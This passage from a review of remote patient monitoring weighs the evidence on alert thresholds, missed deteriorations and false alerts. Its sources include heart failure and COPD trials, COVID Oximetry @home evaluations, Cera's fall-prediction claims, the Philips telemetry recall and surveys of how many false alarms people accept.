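TIM-HF2 provides the strongest of these results, because the trial was large and publicly funded. Monitoring about 29 patients for a year would prevent one death at the trial's death rates. Its main outcome also suits a trial of alerts, because a needless overnight admission counts as one lost day, while a severe deterioration may count as weeks.

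The earlier TIM-HF trial had a similar telemedicine centre but did not reduce deaths. Its researchers looked for the patients who seemed to benefit most, and for TIM-HF2 they then recruited people who had been in hospital with heart failure in the past year. Spethmann and colleagues say that patients without a recent admission do not benefit. One possible reason is that the same alert threshold gives a higher PPV in patients who are more likely to deteriorate.

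Contact with specialists may help patients even without alerts. In another German trial, INH, nurses phoned 352 patients, taught them about heart failure and reviewed readings that the patients took themselves and that were not sent automatically. Another 363 patients had usual care. Significantly fewer of the patients who were phoned died, although their admissions tended to increase. A small trial in *Mobile Phone-Based Telemonitoring for Heart Failure Management* shows how closely alerts and general care can overlap. Clinicians received at least 1,678 email alerts about 50 patients in six months and made 480 calls, often to give instructions or teach patients. They changed medication or gave instructions about it 105 times.

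In IN-TIME, deaths fell by more than half, but heart failure admissions did not fall significantly. The system also reported heart rhythm problems and device faults, so some of the benefit may have come from responding to those. Biotronik, which makes the devices, funded the trial.

Germany made telemonitoring a standard service for some heart failure patients after these trials. Unlike the English and American requirements, the German rules set deadlines for handling alerts. The telemedicine centre must process an alert within 24 hours, and the patient's doctor must learn of any need for action within 48 hours.

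CHAMPION tested adjusting treatment as home readings changed over time, instead of waiting for one threshold to trigger an alert. All 550 patients had a pressure sensor in an artery to the lungs, but doctors used the readings in only one group. That group had 39% fewer heart failure admissions, according to Spethmann and colleagues. Because both groups had the sensor, the difference came from using its readings. Abbott, the sensor's maker, funded the trial.

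Non-randomised studies have also reported large benefits, but they provide weaker evidence. Boehmer, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a Novel Wearable Sensor on Heart Failure Rehospitalization*, followed patients for 90 days after they left hospital. All wore a sensor, but doctors saw the data for only 249 of the 494 patients analysed. Those 249 had a 38% lower rate of heart failure admission than the others (P = 0.03). The researchers recruited the two groups at the same time but did not randomise patients between them, so differences between the patients or their hospitals could explain part of the result. Doctors also knew whose data they could see, which may have affected whom they admitted.

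MANAGE-HF followed 200 patients with HeartLogic and gave clinicians a guide to managing alerts. Clinicians most often responded by adjusting diuretics. *Application of Telemedicine in the Management of Cardiovascular Diseases* reports that the median level of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, fell from 1,316 to 743 over a year. The patients had all had a recent hospital admission or unscheduled visit for heart failure, so many would probably have improved without alerts. The same problem may affect the 67% reduction in heart failure admissions that *heart failure diagnostic alerts prompt pharmacist evaluation and medication optimization* cites from use of HeartLogic outside trials.

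A newer system monitors swelling from heart failure at home without an implant. Cleland (2026), in *Heartfelt Edema Monitor Improves HF Outcomes, May Provide Durable Benefit*, describes a "potentially significant" reduction in repeated heart failure events in the HF-TRACK study.

### Chronic lung disease and COVID-19

Trials in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which narrows the airways, have also had mixed results. *The Role of Digital Tools in the Timely Diagnosis and Prevention* describes a trial by Soriano and colleagues in 229 people with severe COPD who used oxygen at home. Monitoring did not significantly change flare-ups, emergency visits, admissions or deaths. The review suggests that a very sensitive alert threshold may have caused false alerts and extra hospital visits, which could have hidden a benefit. But the monitored patients had more admissions in the year before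 the trial, so they may have been sicker at the start.

An Italian trial, reported in *Home telemonitoring for patients with acute exacerbation of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease*, alerted clinicians only after a second abnormal reading. Operators compared each patient's pulse and oxygen saturation with personal limits and asked for a repeat if either was outside them. This should remove many false alerts caused by poor measurements. However, the operators worked only from 8am to 6pm on weekdays, so a patient who deteriorated on Friday evening might have to wait until Monday for a response. *Clinical outcomes of digital sensor alerting systems in remote monitoring* (Iqbal, Lam and colleagues, 2021) pooled this trial with two others in COPD and found no significant reduction in the length of hospital stays.

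A smaller trial had a much better result. *Effectiveness of Telemonitoring in Patients with Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease in Taiwan* reports 0.23 readmissions per patient over six months with monitoring and 0.68 without. Emergency visits were also lower, at 0.36 per patient with monitoring and 0.91 without. Patients in the two groups phoned the study team about equally often, so the difference is unlikely to come from monitored patients asking for help more often. But the fall in readmissions for COPD itself was not significant. With only about 50 patients per group, a few people with repeated admissions could also have had a large effect on the results.

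*Randomized Controlled Trial to Assess the Feasibility* (Alcoceba-Herrero, Coco-Martín and colleagues, 2024) randomised 342 patients with COVID-19 who were isolating at home in Spain. Both groups received follow-up calls and reported symptoms on an app. One group also had a smartwatch, and a finger oximeter to use three times a day. The system classed an oxygen saturation below 94% as a mild or moderate alert and below 92% as severe, and it graded other vital signs in a similar way.

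Among the 103 monitored patients who completed the trial, the alerts went through several filters:

| Stage | Alerts |
|---|---|
| All alerts from the devices | 60,618 |
| Resolved by the software as technical | 57,657 |
| Sent to healthcare staff | 2,961 |
| Severe | 405 |
| Severe and confirmed by the patient | 5 |

The emergency service phoned the five patients who confirmed a severe alert and found that none needed further care. Primary care staff checked the other 400 severe alerts on a dashboard, phoned the patient for 67% of them and judged that all 400 reflected temporary changes. Alcoceba-Herrero and colleagues say there were no unnecessary escalations to the emergency service, but its five calls were unnecessary.

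The trial can't show whether alerts help patients, because nobody in either group developed pneumonia, was hospitalised or died. It also can't show whether the filters are safe. Asking patients to confirm an alert could delay help for those who are confused or too ill to answer, and the trial had no such patients. The researchers suggest that widespread vaccination explains the mild illness, and that the system might have made a difference in the first wave of the pandemic.

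### Trials of the threshold itself

Iqbal and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of digital alerts, 21 of them randomised. Their pooled hazard ratios were 0.89 for death (0.79 to 1.01) and 0.92 for admission for any cause (0.78 to 1.07). These averages combine systems as different as text messages to doctors and alarms for patients. Iqbal and colleagues therefore call for trials that compare alerting protocols.

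None of the trials above randomised patients to different thresholds for the same algorithm. Most compared a whole monitoring programme with usual care. For example, *Evaluation of mobile health technology combining telemonitoring and teleintervention versus usual care*, by Yun, Comín-Colet and colleagues, reports the HERMeS trial, which tested monitoring and remote care together. *Telemonitoring in Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease (CHROMED)* used an algorithm to detect deterioration, but the 158 controls had usual care rather than a different algorithm. If such a trial finds no benefit, the threshold could have been too low or too high, or it could have been about right but the response to alerts poor.

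SUPPORT-HF2 came closer to testing the software. *Explaining the mixed findings of a randomised controlled trial of telehealth* describes the trial, in which all 202 British patients sent in their symptoms, weight, blood pressure and pulse every day. In one group, software ranked patients by risk and sent tailored alerts to a central team of a cardiologist and specialist nurses. In the other, patients received automatic feedback, and the central team did not process their readings. The trial therefore tested the software and the specialist team together. Its main aim was to improve the use of recommended drugs.

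Other trials vary who receives the alert or whether staff use it at all. NOTIFY-HF, registered with the Australian and New Zealand trials registry (ANZCTR), compares sending HeartLogic alerts to patients through an app with sending them only to the doctor. Unlike DOT-HF, it could help separate the effect of alerting patients from the effect of false alerts, but its main outcome is whether the app is practical. A trial listed by Syfrah, with a target of 135 patients, tests whether adding HeartLogic alerts to standard care reduces admissions.

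A trial comparing two alert thresholds would have to be very large, because most patients would get the same care in both groups. In the TriageHF example, lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% catches 23 more of every 100 admissions. If acting on the extra alerts prevents a quarter of those 23 admissions, the total falls from 100 to about 94. Researchers would need roughly 40,000 patient-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

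Researchers could reduce the number of patient-years needed by randomising only the alerts for scores between the two thresholds, 10% and 20%. For scores in this range, the software would randomly send or withhold an alert, while higher scores would always trigger one. On the same assumptions, this would take about 16,000 patient-years in total instead of nearly 80,000. It would also measure how much patients gain or lose from the extra alerts, which is what a service most needs to know when choosing between the two thresholds.

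## Service records, incident reports and recalls: what goes wrong in use

Most randomised trials of alerts are too small to include rare failures. Service records cover thousands of patients in ordinary care, while incident reports and recalls describe failures that accuracy studies don't test for, such as someone switching off an analysis step. These sources mostly count what happened to patients, so it is often hard to tell from them whether an alert was right.

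### How often patients return to hospital

In their reports to Medicare, American hospitals count any transfer from home to a hospital ward as an escalation, according to CMS's *Acute Hospital Care at Home Data Release Fact Sheet* (2026). They count a death as unanticipated if it occurs at any point in the hospitalisation, including after a transfer, unless the patient was in hospice or palliative care.

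*Initial Findings From an Acute Hospital Care at Home Waiver Initiative* covers 11,159 patients treated up to March 2023. Staff transferred 7.2% of them to hospital, and 38 (0.34%) died unexpectedly, most from worsening COVID-19. Thirty-five of the 38 had returned to hospital and spent several days there before dying. MedPAC gives almost the same death rate, 0.36%.

Staff recognised that something was wrong before 92% of these deaths, and only three of more than 10,000 patients who were never transferred died unexpectedly. But some of the 35 patients who died after transfer may have reached hospital too late for treatment to work. We also can't tell from these figures what alert software contributed, because the programme requires two home visits a day with or without it.

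At other services, the rate of return to hospital depends on the patients and on how a return is defined. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Hospital at home* reports a study of 5,858 Medicare patients in the year to June 2023, of whom 6.2% returned to hospital for at least 24 hours and 0.5% died. *Implementation of a virtual and in-person hybrid hospital-at-home model* reports that 19 patients (2.8%) in a Mayo Clinic programme returned to hospital and none died during the programme. Five of the 19 were treated and home again within 24 hours, so the rate would be about 2% if only stays of at least 24 hours were counted, as in the Medicare study.

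Patients with heart failure return to hospital more often. Mass General's *One in Ten Home Hospital Patients With Heart Failure Requires Escalation* reports a return rate of 10% for 437 stays in Boston, and earlier studies found rates of up to 16%. In England, the Bristol virtual wards had a rate of 7%. Shaw, Almogheer and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world outcomes from 2,905 episodes of hospital at home care*, report 14% for a service in West Hertfordshire that treats heart and lung disease. They also counted patients admitted to hospital within 24 hours of leaving the service.

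### Needed, avoidable or late

Two very different services could both have a transfer rate of 7%. Suppose each treats 1,000 patients and transfers 70. In the first, 65 of the 70 needed hospital care, and all 65 arrived in time. In the second, only 40 needed it, and 20 of those arrived a day late. Both would report the same number of escalations to CMS.

Nicolás, Parra-Plaza and Ugarte (2026) argue that reporting a single rate in this way can lead to wrong conclusions. David Levine, who led the study of 5,858 patients, told Chief Healthcare Executive that nobody knows what the right rate is. He thinks anything under 10% is probably reasonable, and that a rate of zero would mean the service had chosen patients who weren't ill enough.

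Some transfers back to hospital involve neither a false alert nor a missed deterioration. *Patient Characteristics and Outcomes of Acute Pancreatitis Managed in a Hospital-at-Home Program* reports a transfer rate of 10%, which includes patients who went back for procedures such as gallbladder removal. A death at home isn't always a missed deterioration either. Mirón-Rubio, de la Corte-Carmona and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Associations with Hospital Escalation Among COVID-19 Patients Receiving Remdesivir*, describe one death in 78 stays in Madrid, that of a frail care home resident whose family had declined a transfer.

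Identifying unnecessary transfers requires someone to review each one. Cornillon, Loiseau and colleagues (2016), in *Reasons for transferral to emergency departments of terminally ill patients*, did this for palliative care and hospital-at-home patients at four French emergency departments. They used the reason for the transfer, the emergency doctor's conclusion, the tests and treatment given and the patient's outcome to decide which visits were potentially avoidable. They also checked whether the patient had phoned the hospital-at-home service first. Because reviewers know the outcome, they may call a visit avoidable even when sending the ambulance was right, for example if a patient's oxygen saturation falls to 86% at home and recovers in the ambulance.

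Late transfers are harder to find, because a reviewer has to judge when staff should have acted. In Madrid, the four patients who went back to hospital had been at home for a median of 13 days, compared with 6 days for the others. Mirón-Rubio and colleagues suggest that staff may have delayed some decisions. But a longer stay also gives more time for something to go wrong, and four patients are too few to tell which explanation is right.

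A British study, *Length of stay and economic sustainability of virtual ward care*, found that virtual ward patients were more likely to be readmitted than patients discharged from hospital, and less likely to survive once readmitted. Late recognition of deterioration could explain the lower survival, but so could differences in how ill the two groups were.

Other comparisons with hospital care favour treatment at home. In *Outcomes Associated With Hospital at Home vs Traditional Inpatient Stay*, 3.5% of hospital-at-home patients needed intensive care, compared with 7.9% of matched hospital patients. Shaw and colleagues found that the odds of dying within 90 days were 57% lower for patients treated at home than for matched inpatients. Selection probably explains some of this benefit, because services accept patients they consider stable enough to go home. Shaw and colleagues matched patients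 on age, diagnoses, earlier admissions and other factors, but not on vital signs.

### COVID Oximetry @home

In November 2020, NHS England launched a national programme to detect low oxygen in people with COVID-19, some of whom had dangerously low levels without feeling breathless. In *Population-level impact of a pulse oximetry remote monitoring programme on mortality*, Beaney, Clarke and colleagues (2022) report that people with symptoms could receive a finger oximeter if they were at least 65 or at high risk from the disease. The programme advised them to call the emergency services if a reading was 92% or lower, and to contact primary care if it was 93% or 94%.

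Each of these thresholds triggers a different response, but here the patient had to apply them. Some areas also collected readings through an app or by phone, and the amount of contact with staff varied.

The evaluations compared admissions and deaths within 28 days of a positive test or an emergency department visit. In the table, an odds ratio of 1.12 means that the odds were 12% higher with the programme, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The full names of the three studies not yet introduced are:

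- Conti, Pariza and colleagues (2025), in *A synthetic control evaluation of the use of pulse oximeters*
- Beaney, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of a pulse oximetry remote monitoring programme on mortality*
- Rubinstein, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Patient use of pulse oximetry to support management of COVID-19*

| Evaluation | Comparison | Admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
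| Beaney and colleagues, 2022 | 217,650 eligible people, before and after local launch | Odds ratio 1.12 (1.05 to 1.20) | Odds ratio 1.06 (0.93 to 1.21) |
| Conti and colleagues | 6 areas with high uptake, 20 with low | 2.4 fewer per 100 people (14.5 fewer to 9.7 more) | 0.3 fewer per 100 people (2.9 fewer to 8.7 more) |
| Beaney and colleagues, 2023 | 639 people enrolled after an emergency department visit, 14,982 not enrolled | Odds ratio 1.59 (1.32 to 1.91) | Odds ratio 0.48 (0.25 to 0.93) |
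| Rubinstein and colleagues | 3,301 people enrolled in Greater Manchester, 46,552 not enrolled | Odds ratio 1.86 (1.54 to 2.25) | Odds ratio 0.50 (0.25 to 0.98) |

The first two studies found no effect on deaths, while the other two found that deaths halved and admissions rose.

### Why the evaluations disagree

The first two studies counted everyone who was eligible, whether or not they had an oximeter. Local services reported enrolling only 5,527 people, about 4% of those eligible after the services opened. If the programme halved deaths among the people enrolled, deaths in the whole eligible population would fall by about 2%. The 2022 study could not have detected a change that small, so its result does not contradict the other two.

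Comparing areas with high and low uptake should help establish whether the programme reduced deaths, but the estimates were too imprecise. About 2.6% of eligible people died, and Conti and colleagues' confidence interval includes a reduction of 2.9 deaths per 100 people, so their result is compatible with the programme preventing every death or doing serious harm. *The impact of remote home monitoring of people with COVID-19*, another national study, compared areas by programme coverage and found no significant effect on deaths or admissions either.

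The programme probably did not cause most of the 12% rise in the odds of admission in the 2022 study. To do so, it would have had to cause about one extra admission for every three people enrolled, whereas the emergency department study found only about seven per 100. The more severe Alpha variant was spreading at the same time and may explain part of the rise. These estimates depend on incomplete enrolment data. *Policy Considerations for National Virtual Hospitals* cites more than 19,000 patients monitored at 26 English sites, but that total includes people on COVID-19 virtual wards.

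The two patient-level studies avoid the problem of low enrolment. In the emergency department study, 11 of 743 enrolled people died. Compared with the rates among people who were not enrolled, that was about nine fewer deaths, but they had about 53 more admissions, or roughly six for each death avoided. Greater Manchester had about ten extra admissions for each death avoided in the first 28 days. If the programme caused these differences, its cut-offs were well worth using, because few people would consider ten admissions as bad as a death.

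But the people who received oximeters may already have been healthier. The Manchester services discharged patients who had not deteriorated within 14 days of their first symptoms. Between day 28 and the end of the first year, about 1.5% of enrolled patients died, compared with 2.3% of the others. Preventing severe COVID-19 may also prevent some later deaths, but a difference that lasts so long after monitoring ends suggests that the groups differed from the start. Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences in the severity of illness could have affected their results.

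Comparing only the patients who went into hospital can also exaggerate the benefit. Among these patients, 6.5% of those enrolled in the emergency department study needed critical care, compared with 11.0% of the others. But a larger share of the enrolled patients went into hospital, including some who were probably less ill. Among all patients, 1.5% of those enrolled needed critical care, compared with 1.7% of the others, so most of the apparent benefit disappears.

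The same problem affects studies that include only people in hospital. Rubinstein and colleagues describe an earlier study of 748 hospital patients, in which those who had used oximetry at home before admission had 79% lower odds of dying. Suppose that 100 severely ill patients go into hospital and 20 die. If a more cautious cut-off for admission also brings in 100 people who would have recovered at home, the death rate among hospital patients falls from 20% to 10%, although no lives are saved.

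Random assignment would avoid these biases. Rubinstein and colleagues cite an interim analysis of a trial that added oximetry to a service in which patients already had support from nurses and text messages about breathlessness. Deaths, hospital admissions and days spent alive and out of hospital did not differ between the groups, but few patients had died or gone into hospital by then. The Spanish trial of home monitoring had the same problem, because nobody became seriously ill.

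ARC Wessex's *Enabling safe national adoption of remote oxygen monitoring for COVID-19 patients* reports lower mortality and shorter hospital stays among patients monitored in its own region. It attributes the variation in the national findings to enrolment, data quality and differences in how areas ran the programme.

According to Conti and colleagues, NHS England intended patients in the programme to monitor themselves with little help from clinicians. Many areas instead set up services that needed a lot of staff, so they could take fewer patients. Closer contact may have made missed deterioration less likely for enrolled patients, but it left others with no monitoring.

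### Cera: 5,000 alerts a day

Cera, a British home-care company, uses software to predict falls and illness from information that carers and others record in an app. In March 2025, NHS England announced in *Nationwide roll out of artificial intelligence tool that predicts falls and viruses* that the tool could predict a patient's risk of falling with "97% accuracy". The tool was used in more than 2 million home visits a month and sent up to 5,000 high-risk alerts a day. NHS England said the tool was preventing as many as 2,000 falls and hospital admissions a day.

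Two million visits a month is about 66,000 a day, so there is roughly one alert for every 13 visits. That rate is plausible, since PRESAGE CARE, the French home-care system, sent one for every 12.

The accuracy figure is a weak measure of the software's performance when falls are rare. NHS England states that around half of people aged 80 and over fall at least once a year, a risk of about 1.3% per week. Even if 3% of Cera's clients fell each week, software that never sent an alert would be 97% accurate.

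Heger, Windle and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Applying Predictive Models to Identify Patients at Increased Risk*, give more useful figures, 83% accuracy and 61% sensitivity, for a Cera model that predicts falls within seven days. The table applies those figures to 1,000 clients in one week, assuming 30 fall.

| | Client falls | Client does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 18 | 158 |
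| **No alert** | 12 | 812 |

The PPV is about 10%, which means nearly nine false alerts for every true one. This model is less accurate than software that never sends an alert, but it is more useful because it catches 18 falls. The false alerts may be acceptable if the response is to move a rug or check someone's shoes, but not if it is an extra visit the company can't staff.

The claim about prevention is harder to accept. For 5,000 alerts to prevent 2,000 falls and admissions, 40% of them would each have to avert one. With a PPV of 10%, only 500 of the alerts would come before a fall, and carers could not prevent all of those falls. The true share could be higher than 10%, because the tool also sends alerts about illness and Cera may have improved the model since the 2024 study. But even on the most favourable reading of the PRESAGE CARE data, only 30% of alerts averted a hospitalisation.

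If each client has one visit a day, Cera looks after about 66,000 people. Preventing 2,000 falls and admissions a day would then mean preventing about 11 a year for each client, on top of any that still happened. The figure would be higher if clients had several visits a day, because there would be fewer clients. It would be lower if most had only one or two visits a week, but Heger and colleagues describe the visits as frequent and daily. The 2,000 may include cases where carers responded to an alert and no fall or admission followed. Most people who get a false alert don't fall either, so that method would count many false alerts as successes.

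NHS England also says that the tool reduces hospitalisations by up to 70%. It refers to a successful trial in July 2023 and to research on savings, but does not name the studies or give a comparison group. The 2024 study's five authors all work for Cera, so neither source provides an independent evaluation. An evaluator could check the claims by running the software silently in a control group.

### Philips: a disabled step in heart monitoring

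In December 2024, Philips told American clinics that its heart monitoring service had for two years failed to pass on some abnormal heart rhythms. Patients wear a device at home that records the heart's electrical activity. Software analyses the recordings and sends possible problems to a technician, who reports serious ones to the patient's doctor.

According to the FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, outpatient heart-monitoring software did not send some events to a technician between July 2022 and July 2024. Some of these events met the criteria for notifying the doctor, including dangerously fast rhythms and blocks in the heart's electrical signals. The FDA knew of 109 reported injuries and two deaths related to the problem, and gave the recall its most serious classification.

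The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) explains that a step called secondary analysis had been disabled, and lists the cause as "use error". Changing the alert threshold would not have helped with events that never reached a technician. An accuracy study of the algorithm could have found excellent sensitivity while the step was disabled.

A patient benefits only if every step between the sensor and the doctor works. If the algorithm detects 95% of events, the software routes 90% of those to a technician, and the technician reports 95% of those correctly, the doctor hears about only 81% of events. These percentages are invented because the FDA does not say what share of events went unreviewed.

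A fault that stops alerts is hard to notice, because a patient whose alerts have stopped looks the same as one who is well. A fault that doubled the number of false alerts would probably lead technicians to complain within days. A service can look for missing alerts by tracking how many it receives per patient each week and by regularly sending a test event through the whole system.

Philips offered to reanalyse the old recordings, and doctors could choose this for all, some or none of their patients. Newly found urgent events would appear in a summary report instead of going through the usual urgent channels. These warnings would arrive at least five months late, and in some cases more than two years late.

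### Oximeters that read too high on darker skin

The oximeter error that NICE warns about can cause missed deterioration in some patients but not others. The table shows what would happen under the COVID Oximetry @home rules if a device read three percentage points too high.

| True saturation | Advice with an accurate device | Advice with a reading 3 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | Contact primary care | None |
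| 92% | Call the emergency services | None |
| 90% | Call the emergency services | Contact primary care |
| 89% | Call the emergency services | Call the emergency services |

Changing the cut-off for everyone would not solve this. Raising the emergency cut-off from 92% to 95% would reduce missed deteriorations among patients with inaccurate readings, but patients with accurate readings would have to call an ambulance at 95%, which would cause many more false alerts.

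Separate cut-offs for darker skin would work only if the error were about the same for every patient and device. Comparing each patient's readings with their earlier ones would cancel out a constant error but could miss low oxygen that was present from the start. A more accurate sensor would avoid these compromises.

The evaluations of COVID Oximetry @home can't show whether the cut-offs missed more deteriorations in some ethnic groups. Only 20 of the 743 people enrolled in the emergency department study (2.7%) were Black, compared with 5.8% of those not enrolled, so Black patients were also less likely to receive an oximeter through this route. Conti and colleagues could not analyse ethnic minority patients separately because the data on these patients were too sparse.

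### What incident reports leave out

Patient Safety Learning describes a case in east London in January 2024 in which a wrist alarm did not work. A 77-year-old woman who was prone to falls fell at home in the afternoon or evening while wearing the alarm, and a carer found her the next day. She died of hypothermia in hospital, and the coroner found that the lack of a working alarm had probably contributed. Coroners in England and Wales can write to an organisation when they believe it should act to prevent further deaths, and this coroner warned the council that more people could die if it took no action.

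As with the Philips recall, equipment failed and nobody noticed in time. A wrist alarm is much simpler than software that predicts deterioration, but both can give patients and families a false sense of safety. A relative who trusts the alarm may phone less often, which would leave a patient with a broken alarm less safe than one with no alarm.

Such cases show how alerts can fail, but not how often. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many alarms the council had supplied, how many were broken and how many falls they had correctly reported. The Philips record gives some totals, but even these are hard to use. It lists about 130,000 products in commerce and 41,282 customers, but only one copy of the software. If the 130,000 figure refers to patients, the 111 reported injuries and deaths amount to about 1 in 1,200. The true rate could be higher, because a doctor who never received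 a warning may not know there was anything to report.

Missed deteriorations that cause no lasting harm are even less likely to be reported. If a patient's oxygen level falls overnight without an alert and the patient phones the ward in the morning, staff may treat the problem and never record that the software missed it.

False alerts rarely count as incidents. Suppose that in the hypothetical virtual ward with 14 missed deteriorations and 93 false alerts per 1,000 stays, one miss in ten causes serious harm and staff report half of those cases. For every 10,000 stays, the ward would file about seven incident reports on missed deteriorations and none on its 930 false alerts. A manager who relied on these reports would lower the alert threshold after each one and see no reason to raise it.

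False alerts can cause serious harm that doesn't look like an incident. Each extra admission in the DOT-HF trial would have looked like a sensible response to a warning, and the researchers could detect the excess only because they had a control group.

A service can get a more balanced picture from its own records by checking whether an alert came before each death or unplanned admission, and by recording what staff found and did after every alert, including those that ended with a phone call. It would then have counts of both missed deterioration and false alerts for the same patients over the same period.

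## Surveys and cost models: how much worse is a miss?

The threshold formula uses a cost ratio, the number of false alerts a service should accept for each deterioration it catches. Service records can show only how many it sends. Researchers have tried to estimate the ratio by asking people to choose between false alarms and misses, and by putting a price on each. None of the surveys below covers false alerts in home monitoring for deterioration. The closest setting is night-time alarms for children with epilepsy, and the most detailed figures come from bowel cancer screening.

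Many researchers simply assume a ratio. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) weights a miss five times as heavily as a false positive in three of its four examples, which gives a threshold of about 17%.

In *Patient Preferences for Using Remote Care Technology in Heart Failure*, Al-Naher, Downing and colleagues (2025) asked 93 people with heart failure to choose between hypothetical technologies. Better clinical care mattered most to them, with a weight of 2.0, while convenience, which included not causing extra worry, had a weight of 1.2. These were the right patients to ask, but no option mentioned false alerts or missed deteriorations, so the weights can't be used to work out how much worse a miss is than a false alert.

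### Bowel cancer screening

Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked 75 patients and 50 professionals to choose between two bowel scans. One found 85% of cancers, and the other found 95% but gave more false positives. Each false positive meant an unnecessary colonoscopy, with a 1 in 500 chance of perforating the bowel. The researchers varied the number of false positives to find the most that each person would accept. A second set of questions covered polyps, growths that can turn into cancer.

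| False positives accepted per extra detection (median) | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 4,250 | 1,250 |
| Polyp | 22 | 6 |

The patients' figure for cancer may be too low, because 4,250 was the highest number on offer and 27 of the 72 patients analysed would not trade. But 4,250 unnecessary colonoscopies would cause eight or nine bowel perforations for each extra cancer found. Some patients may accept that, but others may not have weighed the harms, since about a third of the participants who at first refused to trade changed their minds after the researchers stressed them.

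The gap between cancer and polyps also comes partly from their different base rates. Patients accepted a fall in specificity of 85 percentage points for cancer and 55 for polyps, which is not a huge difference. But cancer was 125 times rarer in the scenarios, so the same fall produces far more false positives for each cancer found. If people were reacting to the percentages, their cost ratio would change with the base rate even if their values stayed the same.

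Patients don't always accept more false positives than professionals do. In *Colorectal cancer screening preferences among physicians and individuals at average risk*, the rate of correct negative results accounted for 33% of the influence on lay people's choices and 9% on physicians'. These shares depend on the options offered, so they don't give a ratio either, but they suggest that lay people cared more about avoiding false positives than physicians did.

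### Seizure alarms at home

van Westrhenen, Wijnen and Thijs (2022), in *Parental preferences for seizure detection devices*, offered parents of children with epilepsy six balances between missed seizures and false alarms. The table converts them to counts per ten seizures.

| Sensitivity | PPV | Missed seizures | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra seizure caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 5 | 0 | – |
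| 60% | 83% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 67% | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 80% | 50% | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 90% | 33% | 1 | 18 | 10 |
| 100% | 17% | 0 | 49 | 31 |

The most popular choice was 80% sensitivity, which 29% of parents picked. This choice implies that a missed seizure is as bad as 5 to 10 false alarms. Another 24% picked 90%, which implies that a missed seizure is as bad as 10 to 31 false alarms. Only 49 parents completed the whole survey, so these shares are imprecise. *The Challenging Path to Developing a Mobile Health Device for Epilepsy* describes surveys in which users wanted at least 90% of seizures detected.

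Parents whose children had fewer seizures tended to choose higher sensitivity. This makes sense if the total number of false alarms matters. At 100% sensitivity, a child with ten seizures a year would set off about 49 false alarms a year, while a child with ten a week would set off about 49 a week. The threshold formula treats every false alarm as equally bad, but a tired parent probably minds the fifth one of the night more than the first.

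### Ratios implied by professionals' thresholds

Researchers who choose a threshold also imply how many false alerts they would accept to avoid one miss. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* suggests three thresholds for a hospital risk score. The lowest catches half of the true cases, and a clinician has to view 48 predictions to find each one. With the highest, a clinician views only ten predictions per true case, but the score catches 8% of patients who deteriorate. Moving from the highest threshold to the lowest adds about 54 false predictions for each extra true one. That may be acceptable when a clinician can dismiss a false prediction with a glance at a screen, but not when each one requires a home visit.

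In *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for a threshold that would keep the workload in a Korean hospital to 3 to 10 alarms per 100 patient-days. Their chosen threshold produced 6.4 alarms and had a sensitivity of 59%. The threshold set by the Youden index would have produced 19.2 alarms, with a sensitivity of 78%. If patients stayed about a week on average, this looser threshold would add very roughly 300 alarms for each extra deterioration caught, so rejecting it implies that a miss is less bad than that many extra alarms. Several of the researchers work for AITRICS, the company behind the software.

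These answers range from about 5 to more than 4,000. In the TriageHF example, ratios across that range would justify every choice from sending no alerts to contacting every patient every month. The ratio has to come from people who know what a missed deterioration and a false alert would mean in their own service.

### What the errors cost the people involved

Manufacturers told NICE that reviewing an alert takes staff 5 minutes for CorVue, 20 for HeartLogic and 30 for TriageHF, and Kenny and colleagues used these figures. At £53 an hour, each review costs between £4 and £27. The Liverpool clinic's 257 hours for 197 HeartLogic alerts average 78 minutes each, although some of that time may have gone on other work. Staff can also lose confidence in a system. *From Sentiment to Signal* describes reviews in which intensive care nurses found alarms excessive and said that they eroded trust in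 monitoring.

Monitoring can reassure patients even when it sends no alerts. A patient expert told the committee behind NICE's *Heart failure algorithms for remote monitoring* (2024) that implanted devices give people a sense of security. The committee accepted that false alerts may cause some people needless anxiety, and that others may hesitate to leave home in case the device can't send its data. In the hospital studies covered by *From perception to response*, patients found wearable monitors reassuring, especially at night, but did not want them to replace contact with nurses. In one study, 34 of 142 patients stopped early, for reasons including discomfort and rashes.

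**Carers.** *Parental experiences and perspectives on the value of seizure detection* reports that the value of NightWatch, a night-time seizure alarm, to parents who used it depended on how much it eased their fear and how well they coped with false alarms. In a survey about Dravet syndrome, a severe form of childhood epilepsy, false alarms negatively affected nearly half of carers, according to Dravet Syndrome News' *Nighttime monitoring devices used often by Dravet caregivers*. In *Temporal Divergence of True and False Alarms in Pediatric Nocturnal Seizure Monitoring*, which covers 2,876 NightWatch alarms in 65 children, 30% of the false alarms came between 6am and 9am, when children were waking up. A stricter threshold for those hours could spare parents many false alarms, though it might miss some morning seizures.

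A frail person who goes into hospital unnecessarily may lose strength in bed, catch an infection or become confused, and may then need more help at home. A late admission can mean more severe illness, a longer stay or death. Two small HeartLogic studies give a rough idea of the cost of a longer stay. In one study, patients stayed 16 days without the algorithm and 7 with it. In the other, they stayed 8 days without it and 5 with it. At the £290 a day that Kenny and colleagues use, the extra days cost £870 to £2,610 per admission. But the studies were at serious risk of bias, so earlier detection may not explain the shorter stays.

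### The 2025 economic model

Kenny and colleagues combined some of these costs in a model that compares each implanted device with and without its algorithm. It follows imaginary patients from the age of 60. Each month, a patient either survives or dies, and survivors are assigned the average number of admissions and clinic visits. The model adds up lifetime costs and quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. The researchers used the same death rates with and without the algorithm because they found no comparative evidence on deaths.

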